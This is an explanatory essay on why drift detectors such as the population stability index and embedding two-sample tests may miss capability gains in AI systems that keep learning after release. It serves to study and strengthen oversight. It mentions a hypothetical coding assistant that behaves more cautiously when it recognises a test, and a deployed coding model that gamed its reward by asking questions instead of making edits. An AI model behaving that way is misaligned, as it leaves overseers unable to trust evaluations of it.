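# Why drift detectors built for performance degradation may miss capability gains

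## Drift monitoring and capability gains: what each term means

Drift monitoring is the routine checking of a machine-learning model after its release to find out whether conditions have moved away from those in which its developers tested it. Usually, a program compares recent data with older data and alerts somebody when the two differ by more than a set amount. Most such checks grew out of the worry that a model's performance would decline over time. A newer worry is that a system that keeps learning after release may gain capabilities it lacked when its developers last tested it. A check built to catch declining performance may not detect such gains.

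### Why operators watch their models

A model applies patterns learned from past data to new cases, but the world changes in between. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes drift as the root cause of falling effectiveness in many early-warning and decision-support systems. Its example is the mobile phone, which people used mainly for calls, then as a camera, then for the internet. A model of phone use fitted when people mainly made calls would be little help once they mainly browsed the internet.

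*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), disputes the argument that models should stay fixed so that developers can test them thoroughly. The paper argues that a fixed model's surroundings still change, so the model either degrades or needs a person to intervene. That person uses monitoring to learn when to intervene.

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, while concept drift is a change in the correct answers for given inputs. Suppose a lender trains a model on salaried staff to predict which applicants will fail to repay. If freelancers start to apply in large numbers, that is data drift. If a recession makes an applicant with the same income and history more likely to default, that is concept drift. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for both, calling a change in the inputs "virtual" drift and a change in the correct answers "actual" drift. The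 narrower sense is more useful when the two need to be distinguished.

A drift detector compares recent data with reference data, an earlier sample that counts as normal. Lu and colleagues divide this work into four stages. The detector collects a batch of recent data, optionally reduces it to a few features, measures how far the batch is from the reference data, and tests whether chance alone could explain a distance that large. If chance is an unlikely explanation, the detector raises an alarm. The second stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the later stages can't detect a change that doesn't affect the chosen features.

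Two probabilities describe how good a detector is. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing it is meant to catch has happened. With one check a day, a false-alarm rate of 5% yields about 18 alarms in a year when nothing changes, and a rate of 0.3% yields about one. These rates are the suggested warning and alarm levels for one detector in the survey. Power is the probability of an alarm when the change in question has happened. For a given amount of data, reducing false alarms also reduces power. Power also depends on the change, so a detector may be excellent at catching a surge of freelancers but no better than chance at catching a change its designers never considered.

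### What moves and what stays still

The deployed model is f, and f(x) is its output for an input x. The distribution of inputs, P, describes how often each kind of request comes in, and y is the correct answer. Data drift is a change in P, and concept drift is a change in the probability of y given x. The subscript 0 marks the time of the last test, and 1 marks the present.

In classical monitoring, the model does not change (f₁ = f₀), so any problem must come from outside it, and it makes sense to look for one by comparing P₁ with P₀. When a system learns after release, f₁ differs from f₀, but P₁ may well equal P₀. Users can keep asking for the same things in the same proportions while the system becomes much better at something they rarely ask for.

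If P₁ = P₀, the recent data and the reference data are two samples from the same distribution. A detector that compares only inputs will then raise alarms at its false-alarm rate, however much f has changed, so its alarms give no information about a gain in what the model can do. Detectors that use the model's outputs or errors have more information. In practice, P rarely stays exactly the same either, because people who discover that an assistant has become good at hard tasks will bring it more of them. But this change in inputs comes late, and only if users notice the gain.

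The assumption of a fixed f reaches well beyond drift detection. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, makes the point that many techniques for evaluating AI models and for making them behave as intended presuppose a single static model. (Continual learning is the usual name for learning that carries on during use.)

### Capability, measured performance and behaviour

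To say that a system has become "better" can mean several things, and monitoring tools register some of them far more easily than others.

Capability is what a system can do if it is asked and tries. A coding assistant that could translate an old COBOL payroll program into Java has that capability even when nobody asks for it. Measured performance is a score on tasks that someone has scored. For example, 92 of the 100 Python fixes the assistant wrote last week passed their tests. Behaviour is what the system does in use, which may include refusing to write malware that it could write. A capability gain is an increase in what a deployed system can do since it was last tested, and it can happen without any change in scores or everyday behaviour.

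Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. The paper argues that language model researchers focus mostly on the first case and are quicker to doubt a good score than a bad one. For people monitoring a deployed system, the second case is harder to deal with, and a missing score is harder still. If the system once failed a task, or was never tested on it, they can't be sure whether it can do that task today.

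An evaluator has to infer capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) contrasts performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a given test, with capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the hidden factors behind differences in test scores. The second approach is more informative but harder to carry out, since it requires varied test results and a good understanding of how difficulty and capability combine to produce them. A drift detector in ordinary service has neither and works with whatever traffic comes in.

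### How a released system can change

The definition of "the system" also matters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to record the auxiliary tools, settings and computing budget used to test a model, along with its name and version. Today's agents, systems that act and adjust to the results, illustrate why. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks its state. If f is the whole deployed system, f can change while the model stays the same.

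Gradient Flow's newsletter essay *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the main ways a deployed AI system can learn. The system can accumulate memories, an agent can revise its own instructions, or training can update the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Stored notes are already common. In November 2026, Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* described how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Remembering that a user prefers tabs to spaces is hardly a new capability. A saved procedure for a task the agent used to fail is closer to one, and experimenters have measured gains in agents with memory. Vendors have begun to market this kind of learning. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, a start-up's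 product page, advertises agents that learn from live work and refine their own skills and tools, but it offers no measurements.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a useful hypothetical example of change through training. It describes a coding assistant called CodeBot in two scenarios. In the first, developers train CodeBot, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. Months later they collect feedback, train a second version and evaluate that. In the second, the weights keep updating after release as users accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions. By month six, the weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested.

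The post then describes three hypothetical ways the old evaluation could go out of date. In the first, CodeBot learns more about exploiting software flaws from security researchers' legitimate discussions. The post calls this "capability drift", and it is a capability gain. In the second, CodeBot learns that people who push back against a refusal usually have honest reasons, so it refuses less often. Its behaviour has changed, though its knowledge may not have. In the third, it learns to recognise the style of a formal test and acts more cautiously there than elsewhere, so the test result no longer describes its behaviour in use. These are thought experiments without data, and the post assumes that reading about exploits would make CodeBot able to write them. One remedy the post lists is "drift bounds", which limit how far a model may move from its tested state before it is tested again.

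The post excludes memory from its account because an operator can delete a bad document but can't reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. That distinction matters for repair, but it matters less for detection, since a change to either memory or weights can leave the operator with a system that does more than the one that was tested.

### Has learning after release arrived?

The same author wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale "hasn't arrived for frontier models", the most capable models of the day, and thought it was still some way off. Others agreed at the time. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that frontier models' weights are frozen once the models are released, and that what looks like memory in Claude is a separate store of text that it consults. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that researchers had not yet made continual learning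 robust enough to build into large language models.

The evidence for late 2026 is thinner and less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. In the discussion *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on November 24, Patel (2026) still referred to "the basic learning capabilities that these models lack", using GPT-6 as an example of what current systems can and cannot do. This remark does not come from a sceptic, since Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

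A system much like CodeBot does exist, however. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on its users' reactions. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Engineers then test the new version and release it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the gap between training and deployment has shrunk from months to hours. Strictly, this is still a series of frozen models, each tested before release, so the January verdict still holds for models that learn continuously while in use.

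Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor's check is meant to ensure "no significant regressions", so it looks for a model that has become worse. They also describe a fault that ordinary monitoring caught. Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it incurred no penalty for code it never wrote, and the share of replies containing edits fell. This change affected the product's most common task and showed up in a metric the engineers were already plotting. There is no such plot for a new skill on a task that hardly anyone requests.

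### An invented coding assistant

A model can improve greatly at a rare task while its everyday performance stays the same. Suppose a coding assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and keeps learning from them. Its success rate on everyday work stays at 92%. One request in a million is to find exploitable flaws in a piece of software, and over several months its success rate at that task rises from 5% to 60%.

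At this volume, such a request arrives once every 100 days on average, and the chance that a given month has none is about three in four. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates on each kind of task, weighted by that task's share of requests. The gain therefore lifts the overall rate by 0.000001 × 0.55, or 0.000055 of a percentage point. Chance alone moves the daily rate by about 0.27 of a percentage point (one standard deviation for 10,000 requests at 92% success), roughly 5,000 times as much.

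Yet the gain is large and easy to find with a deliberate test. An operator who gave the assistant 50 flaw-finding tasks would expect two or three successes before the change and 30 after it. A task set to find out whether a system can do something is called a capability probe. The difficulty is that P sets how much each task counts in the traffic, and it can give almost no weight to a capability that matters a great deal.

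### Four questions for any detector

Monitoring methods differ widely in their mathematics, but four questions are enough to predict most of what each would do with the invented assistant.

A drift detector may compare inputs, outputs, internal representations, stated confidence or scored errors. If it compares only inputs, it cannot detect the assistant's new skill, for the reason given above.

A one-sided drift detector reacts to change in only one direction, usually for the worse, while a two-sided detector reacts to change in either direction. An alarm set to trigger when error rises will not trigger when error falls, even on a task where it measures error perfectly.

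A two-sided alarm covers only the tasks the operator scores. An alarm on everyday coding would detect a jump from 92% to 97%, but it would miss any change in flaw-finding, which the operator doesn't score.

A drift monitor's reference can stay fixed or move with each update. Some operators compare every new version with the last one tested in full, while others compare it with the version just before it. Suppose an assistant's success rate on flaw-finding probes rises from 5% to 60% in 100 equal updates, which would take about three weeks at Cursor's pace. Against a fixed reference, the gap grows to 55 percentage points. The gap from one version to the next is never more than 0.55 points, and an operator would need more than ten thousand probes per update to tell a difference that small from chance.

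## The population stability index in credit scoring

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people a model scores still resemble the people whose data was used to build it. The PSI measures how far the shares of cases in a set of bins have moved from reference shares. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its name to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. Insurers, hospitals and engineers have since adopted it.

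The model is usually a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for attributes such as income or number of credit cards, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of default. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain why a bank can't check these probabilities right away. Suppose a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. If the scorecard is accurate, about five of them will default, but the bank has to wait 12 months to count them.

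The PSI needs no outcomes, so the bank can calculate it on this month's applicants. A low value means that the applicants resemble those in the development data, which removes one reason to distrust the scorecard. A high value may lead the bank to rebuild the model. It may also lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018).

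### The formula

The bank sorts cases into bins, for example ten ranges of credit score. Let q be a bin's share of cases in the reference data and p its share now. Then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q),

where the sum runs over all the bins. If a bin's share has grown, both factors are positive. If it has shrunk, both are negative. Either way their product is positive, so every change in a share adds to the index, and changes in different bins can't cancel out.

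The PSI is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction. The divergence from q to p, Σ p × ln(p / q), is the log ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new cases. It generally changes when p and q are swapped, but adding the reverse divergence, Σ q × ln(q / p), makes the result symmetric. Since ln(q / p) = −ln(p / q), the sum simplifies to Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q). *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) identifies this as the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

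A bank can apply the index to the final score or to one attribute at a time. The *psi* function in the R package PDtoolkit handles both and uses ten bins for numerical data by default.

*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* points out that the PSI formula ignores the order of the bins. If the ten bins start out equally full, moving 5% of borrowers from the safest bin to the next safest raises the PSI exactly as much as moving them to the riskiest. An empty bin is a worse problem, because the logarithm in the formula then has no finite value. In one set of the paper's simulations, where software chose the bins automatically, the PSI had a usable value in only 4 of 1,800 runs. The paper proposes adding the equivalent of one extra case, spread evenly over the bins.

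### Thresholds and chance

Lewis suggested that a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Banks still use these thresholds. Yurdakul found few studies of the index's statistical properties and noted that practitioners apply the thresholds without reference to error rates. The thresholds came with no stated false-alarm rate or power. Potgieter and colleagues call them arbitrary.

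If the population has not changed and a bank compares n recent cases with fixed reference shares in B bins, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is B − 1, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 100 cases, that average is 0.09, just below Lewis's first threshold.

With ten bins, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is n × PSI = 16.919, the critical value in Scribbr's *Chi square table* (2022). This means a PSI of 0.17 for 100 cases and 0.0017 for 10,000. Lewis's threshold of 0.10 gives a 5% false-alarm rate only at about 169 cases. If the reference data are also a sample, of the same size as the recent data, chance affects both samples and the PSI threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate doubles.

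Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. The results for ten bins were as follows.

| Cases | Alarms with no change | Alarms when the true index is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

As the sample grows, the PSI settles closer to its true value of 0.1, which is below the alarm level. This is why more data doesn't make the change easier to detect in the last column, as it usually would. A bank that also investigated at 0.10 would do better.

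The same problem appears in the South African bank data that Potgieter and colleagues examined. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, a PSI of 0.31 exceeded Lewis's threshold for rebuilding the model but not a chi-square threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate. In a portfolio of 10,000, a PSI of 0.015 was far below Lewis's thresholds but too large to attribute to chance, even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Chi-square thresholds have their own weakness, since they flag trivial changes in large enough samples. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a customer base of 100,000 in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test, rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI is 0.0001, and few lenders would care about a change this small.

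Burakov and Sudjianto propose adding error bars to the index. They calculated it weekly for the number of credit inquiries per loan applicant and found a sharp spike in April 2020. The error bars were very wide because lockdown had cut applications in their sample to as few as 82 a week. From May onward the index was lower but stayed elevated, with error bars that excluded zero, which they interpreted as real drift.

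The paper's warning about weeks with few observations is sound, but the chi-square threshold is a safer test for drift than checking whether the error bars exclude zero. When the reference sample is large, the paper's formula makes the standard error about √(PSI / n), so a 95% interval excludes zero whenever n × PSI is above 3.84. With ten bins, this happens more than nine times in ten even when nothing has changed.

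### A distance has no direction

Better thresholds would tell a bank more reliably that its applicants have changed, but not whether the change is for the better. Suppose a lender has two bins, low-risk and high-risk, and the shares move from 50/50 to 60/40. Then

PSI = 0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) + (−0.10) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

If the shares later return from 60/40 to 50/50, both differences and both logarithms change sign, and the PSI is again about 0.04. It is also about 0.04 if the shares move from 50/50 to 40/60, making high-risk applicants the majority. The PSI is a symmetric distance, so it does not show the direction of a shift. An analyst can see the direction by looking at the bins, but an alarm set on the index alone would treat all three moves alike.

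Some alternatives do have a direction. Du Pisanie and colleagues review the population accuracy index, which compares the average variance of a model's estimates for current customers with the average at development. A value above 1 means that the estimates have become less precise, and a value below 1 means that they have become more precise. The calculation uses only the customers' attributes and the original model, so a low value means that the bank is now seeing customers who are easier to assess with that model, not that the model has improved.

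The population accuracy index can also miss a complete change of population. In a small example from du Pisanie and colleagues, an attribute had the values −2, 1 and 1 when the model was developed and now has the values 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The two sets don't overlap, yet the index is 0.86, which by its rule of thumb means no substantial change.

### From useless to perfect with an index of zero

The PSI can also stay at zero while a model improves as much as any model could. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two periods. In each period, 100 borrowers default, and the scores are spread evenly across ten bins, with 100 borrowers in each bin.

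In the first period, each of the ten bins contains ten defaults. A borrower in the lowest bin is as likely to default as one in the highest, so the score is useless. The lender then updates the model, and in the second period all 100 defaults are in the lowest bin. A lender who refused everyone in that bin would have avoided every default without losing any good customers.

Each bin's share is 10% in both periods, so p − q = 0 in every bin and the PSI is exactly 0. It would also be 0 if the periods were reversed and the model went from perfect to useless. The index compares shares of cases and does not measure whether the model's answers are right, so no threshold or sample size would let it detect either change.

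The information value of a credit score would register this gain. Analysts calculate it with the same formula as the PSI, but let p be a bin's share of all the borrowers who defaulted and q its share of all those who repaid. Burakov and Sudjianto show that both measures are Jeffreys divergences and differ only in which two groups the analyst compares.

In the first period the information value is 0, because defaulters and repayers have the same distribution across the bins. In the second it is infinite, because the lowest bin contains no repayers. A less extreme improvement, with half the defaults in the lowest bin and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, still leaves the PSI at 0 but gives an information value of about 1.26. By the usual rule of thumb, anything above 0.30 is strong.

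To calculate the information value, the lender needs labels showing who defaulted, which banks eventually get. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, describes two kinds of check. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and the guidance discusses the response in terms of "model deterioration". A bank that does both will learn that a scorecard has improved about a year late, when the defaults come in. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

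### Inputs and scores

The changes the PSI can detect also depend on whether the bank applies it to the model's inputs or to its scores. A PSI computed on inputs such as income and age cannot detect a change in the model, and neither can any other detector that compares only inputs.

When the index is calculated on scores, it sometimes moves because a model has improved. Suppose a cautious scorecard puts 10% of applicants in a low-risk bin, 80% in a middle bin and 10% in a high-risk bin. After an update, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The PSI is 0.72, almost three times Lewis's upper threshold. The new model may have learned to tell good borrowers from bad ones, so it no longer puts most applicants in the middle. But a model that had become overconfident and was sending applicants to the outer bins at random could produce the same shares, and therefore the same PSI.

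Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model or to anyone's ability to pay. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs a check on every potential customer for marketing, everyone has one more enquiry, and some people move to a riskier bin although their actual risk is the same.

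Comparing the PSI for scores with the PSI for inputs can narrow down the cause. If the distribution of scores has shifted but the joint distribution of the inputs has not, the model must have changed. Calculating a separate PSI for each attribute gives weaker evidence, because the combinations of attributes may have shifted while each attribute's own distribution stayed the same. Even when the model has clearly changed, the index does not show whether it has become better or worse.

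The index is also used outside lending. *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models* (2023) applies it to autonomous-driving images with added noise and reports promising results in detecting the shift. The purpose is again to guard against drops in performance. Lenders see loan defaults a year later, which can reveal what the index missed. Operators who adopt the PSI in other fields do not automatically have such a second check.

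The coding assistant from the previous section would be a hard case for the PSI even with well-chosen bins. Text has no natural bins, which is one reason operators often measure distances between embeddings instead. But suppose the assistant's operator sorts replies by type and reserves one bin for working exploits. The assistant's improvement at this rare task raises that bin's share of replies from 0.05 to 0.6 per million, which adds 0.00000055 × ln 12, or about 0.0000014, to the PSI. Lewis's lower threshold is about 70,000 times higher. To fill the bin correctly, the operator would also have to test whether each exploit works, which would already be scoring the task.

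## Embedding drift and the "Failing Loudly" experiments

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model uses to represent a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Free text has no natural bins, but an operator can embed last month's requests and this week's, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets of points could plausibly come from the same distribution.

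Comparing embeddings is now routine. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists it as a way to detect a change in meaning. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, gives the usual reason for monitoring embeddings, which is that a change in them may reduce model quality.

### How a two-sample test works

The operator first passes both samples through the same encoder, the model that computes the embeddings. If the encoder were updated between the two samples, the same request would get two different embeddings, and the test would report a change in the encoder as a change in the traffic.

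The next step is usually to reduce the number of dimensions, for example from 384 to 32, because a test on fewer dimensions often needs less data.

The operator can then test each dimension separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap, across all values z, between the share of reference points below z and the share of recent points below z. With 32 independent dimensions and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, at least one false alarm would occur about 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

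The alternative is to test all the dimensions together with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This needs a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two points from 1 (identical) down towards 0 (far apart). Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the recent sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

If points within each sample have an average similarity of 0.60 and points from different samples average 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the program pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original.

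Neither statistic has a direction. Both stay the same if the reference and recent samples trade places, as the PSI does.

### The experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this procedure. They noted that there were no settled best practices at the time for data as complex as images. The title refers to the tendency of machine-learning systems to fail silently when their inputs change.

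Rabanser and colleagues used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They left the reference images alone and altered the others. Some alterations added random noise at one of three strengths, and others rotated, shifted and enlarged the images. One made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Another removed some of the images of one class, so the mix changed but no individual image did. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the tests used between 10 and 10,000 images. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% and averaged their results over five random splits of the data.

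"Failing Loudly" also compared ways of reducing the dimensions. The options included no reduction, an untrained autoencoder (a network with random weights that compresses an image to 32 numbers), and the outputs of an ordinary image classifier, which are the ten probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. The paper also tested a "domain classifier", a separate model trained to tell reference images from recent ones, and treated better-than-chance accuracy as evidence of a shift.

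The table gives the share of simulated shifts that four of these methods detected.

| Recent images | Classifier's probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Untrained autoencoder, MMD | No reduction, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 72% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities did best overall. The researchers were surprised that testing each dimension separately, even with the strict Bonferroni correction, worked about as well as the joint test.

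Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 1,000 images, the best method caught 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. When an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, the method caught it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. Removing images of one class was the simulation most like a change in what users ask for. The method caught it only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

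The winning method runs on the classifier's own outputs, which complicates the claim that a detector of this kind can't register a change in the model. The classifier was frozen in these experiments. If it had kept learning and an operator had compared its new outputs with stored old ones, the outputs would have differed even if the images had not changed, and the alarm could have gone off after an improvement as easily as after a decline. Rerunning the reference images through the updated classifier would remove this difference, because both sets of outputs would then come from the same model. This is the better way to detect data drift, but it prevents the test from detecting changes in the model.

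The images and networks are small by today's standards, but the methods remain in use. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) used the versions in the Alibi Detect software package. The paper also warns that the result of any such test can depend on how the operator represents the data.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

An alarm from any of these tests means only that the two samples differ. Rabanser and colleagues used the domain classifier to try to find out whether the difference mattered. They took the images it most confidently placed in the recent sample, obtained correct labels for them and checked how often the original model classified them correctly. If the model's accuracy was poor, they judged the shift harmful.

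One experiment in "Failing Loudly" used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference photographs showed the objects from 0° to 175° and the recent ones from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier recognised the objects just as well from the other side. The tests also detected a harmless shift in MNIST itself, whose training and test images had been assumed to be a random split. Many of the images responsible were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set and were more open and centred in the test set.

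The procedure needs correct labels, which "Failing Loudly" acknowledges is a strong assumption, although one label for every 100 to 1,000 images was enough. It also has no category for improvement. A shift to images that the model handled better than before would pass as harmless, because only poor accuracy counts against a shift. An operator could easily change this by recording gains in accuracy as well as losses, and would then have some evidence of gains on unfamiliar work, though only on work that users had already sent.

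### Embeddings of language-model traffic

More recent studies have applied the same idea to the requests people send to language models. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They divided requests from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods and compared samples of 1,000 from earlier and later periods. Their main measure was MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average, while samples from different periods scored 0.54. The difference grew with the time between samples.

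Seegmiller and Preum also examined 30 pairs of requests from earlier and later periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer and more specific. One early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one gave detailed rules for writing instructions to an image generator. The researchers suggest that users' expectations may have changed as they learned what the models could do.

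Yet the study treats drift as a cause of poor performance. It compared how models trained only on earlier requests and models also trained on later data answered later requests. The models with older data lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. The abstract gives a much higher average loss rate of 73%, but that figure also includes comparisons between user groups and between regions, where the losses were close to 90%.

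Privacy rules can prevent an operator from working with the text of requests at all. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected system labels each request on most of 21 descriptors, such as purpose, subject, tone and required answer length. Only the labels leave the system, and engineers compare their distribution with that of a test set.

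The comparison produces a score of 1 for identical distributions and 0 for ones no more alike than a random reshuffling would make them. An older, hand-made set of Excel tasks scored 0.284 against a week of traffic in April 2026, and a new set built to match the traffic scored 0.917. Part of this gap reflects design, not drift, because engineers had built the old set to cover the product's features rather than to mirror what people asked for. The gap still affected the results, as the product's average accuracy rating fell from 4.29 out of 5 on the old tasks to 3.71 on the new ones. The descriptors are bins, much like those in the PSI, so the comparison detects a new kind of request only if it changes the share of a label the engineers have defined.

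Other researchers use embeddings to detect attackers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries. Each query may look normal by itself, so the detector compares a window of embedded queries with a reference sample of benign traffic. A two-sample test suits this problem well because the attacker's queries make up a large part of the window.

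### The invented coding assistant

The coding assistant from the first section goes from 5% to 60% success at finding software flaws, a task that makes up one in a million of its requests. A test on embeddings of the requests can't detect this gain while users keep asking for the same things, and neither can any other test on inputs alone.

The operator could embed the assistant's answers instead. These change when the assistant finds a flaw that it would previously have missed, so in principle a detector could pick up the gain. But only 0.55 answers in a million go from failure to success. Even if all of these moved to the far end of a single dimension, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap would be 0.00000055. When each sample contains 10,000 answers, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.012. To have a reasonable chance of detecting the gain, the operator would need more than ten trillion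 answers in each sample, or over three million years of traffic.

A change in style affects far more answers. If an update taught the assistant to begin each reply with a summary, or to write half as many comments in its code, the embeddings of all 10,000 of a day's answers could shift. The test would very likely raise an alarm, even though the assistant would be no more capable than before. Skill can also change while the wording barely does. A working exploit and a broken one may differ by a single number, and a general-purpose encoder would probably place them close together.

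Existing monitors of answers have to allow for this. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) averages the embeddings of a model's safe answers and flags any new answer that is unusually far from that average. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) measures how far each answer is from a reference answer that fits the chatbot's intended persona. Its monitor sends distant answers for review instead of blocking them, because legitimate answers also vary.

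A larger distance also doesn't reliably mean a larger effect on performance. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested programs that try to recognise AI-written text. The researchers trained the programs on text from ChatGPT and expected them to do worse on text from language models whose embeddings lay further from ChatGPT's. On all three distance measures, the programs instead tended to do better on text from the more distant models.

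### Do better systems attract harder requests?

Drift detectors can still pick up a capability gain indirectly, even though they never examine the model, because users who notice that a system has improved bring it harder or different work, which changes the requests.

Some of the best evidence comes from Cursor, the company that retrains its coding model on its users' reactions. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study by Cursor and an economist at the University of Chicago of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Two much stronger models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out in that period. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Simple messages rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Requests for help with documentation rose by 62%, but requests about the appearance of user interfaces rose by only 15%.

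A two-sample test could detect this sort of change. Suppose that every message is either simple or complex, and that both were equally common at the start. By the end, 58% would be complex. The PSI for this shift is only about 0.025, far below the level at which banks start to worry, but a test on a thousand messages from each period would very likely detect it.

The timing is less encouraging, because developers at first used the better models for more of the same work and gave them more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that people needed time to discover what the models could do and firms needed time to reorganise their work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described a similar experience in early January, writing that the two models from late 2025 felt like a turning point at which "a whole bunch of much harder coding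 problems open up".

Usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows an even larger shift. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

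Better models are probably part of the explanation, but several other things changed at the same time. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June, OpenAI released new desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan, and existing users gained experience. The measure also rises when people send more requests. If one request in 20 is an hour-long task, someone who sends 10 requests has a 40% chance of including at least one such task, while someone who sends 24 has a 71% chance. The increase in eight-hour tasks is harder to explain this way, since it would take about 14 times as many requests per user.

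Longer requests are even weaker evidence. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in the year to November 2025. Programming accounted for most of the growth. But coding tools add files and instructions to requests automatically, so requests can get longer without the tasks getting harder.

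### Other reasons why requests change

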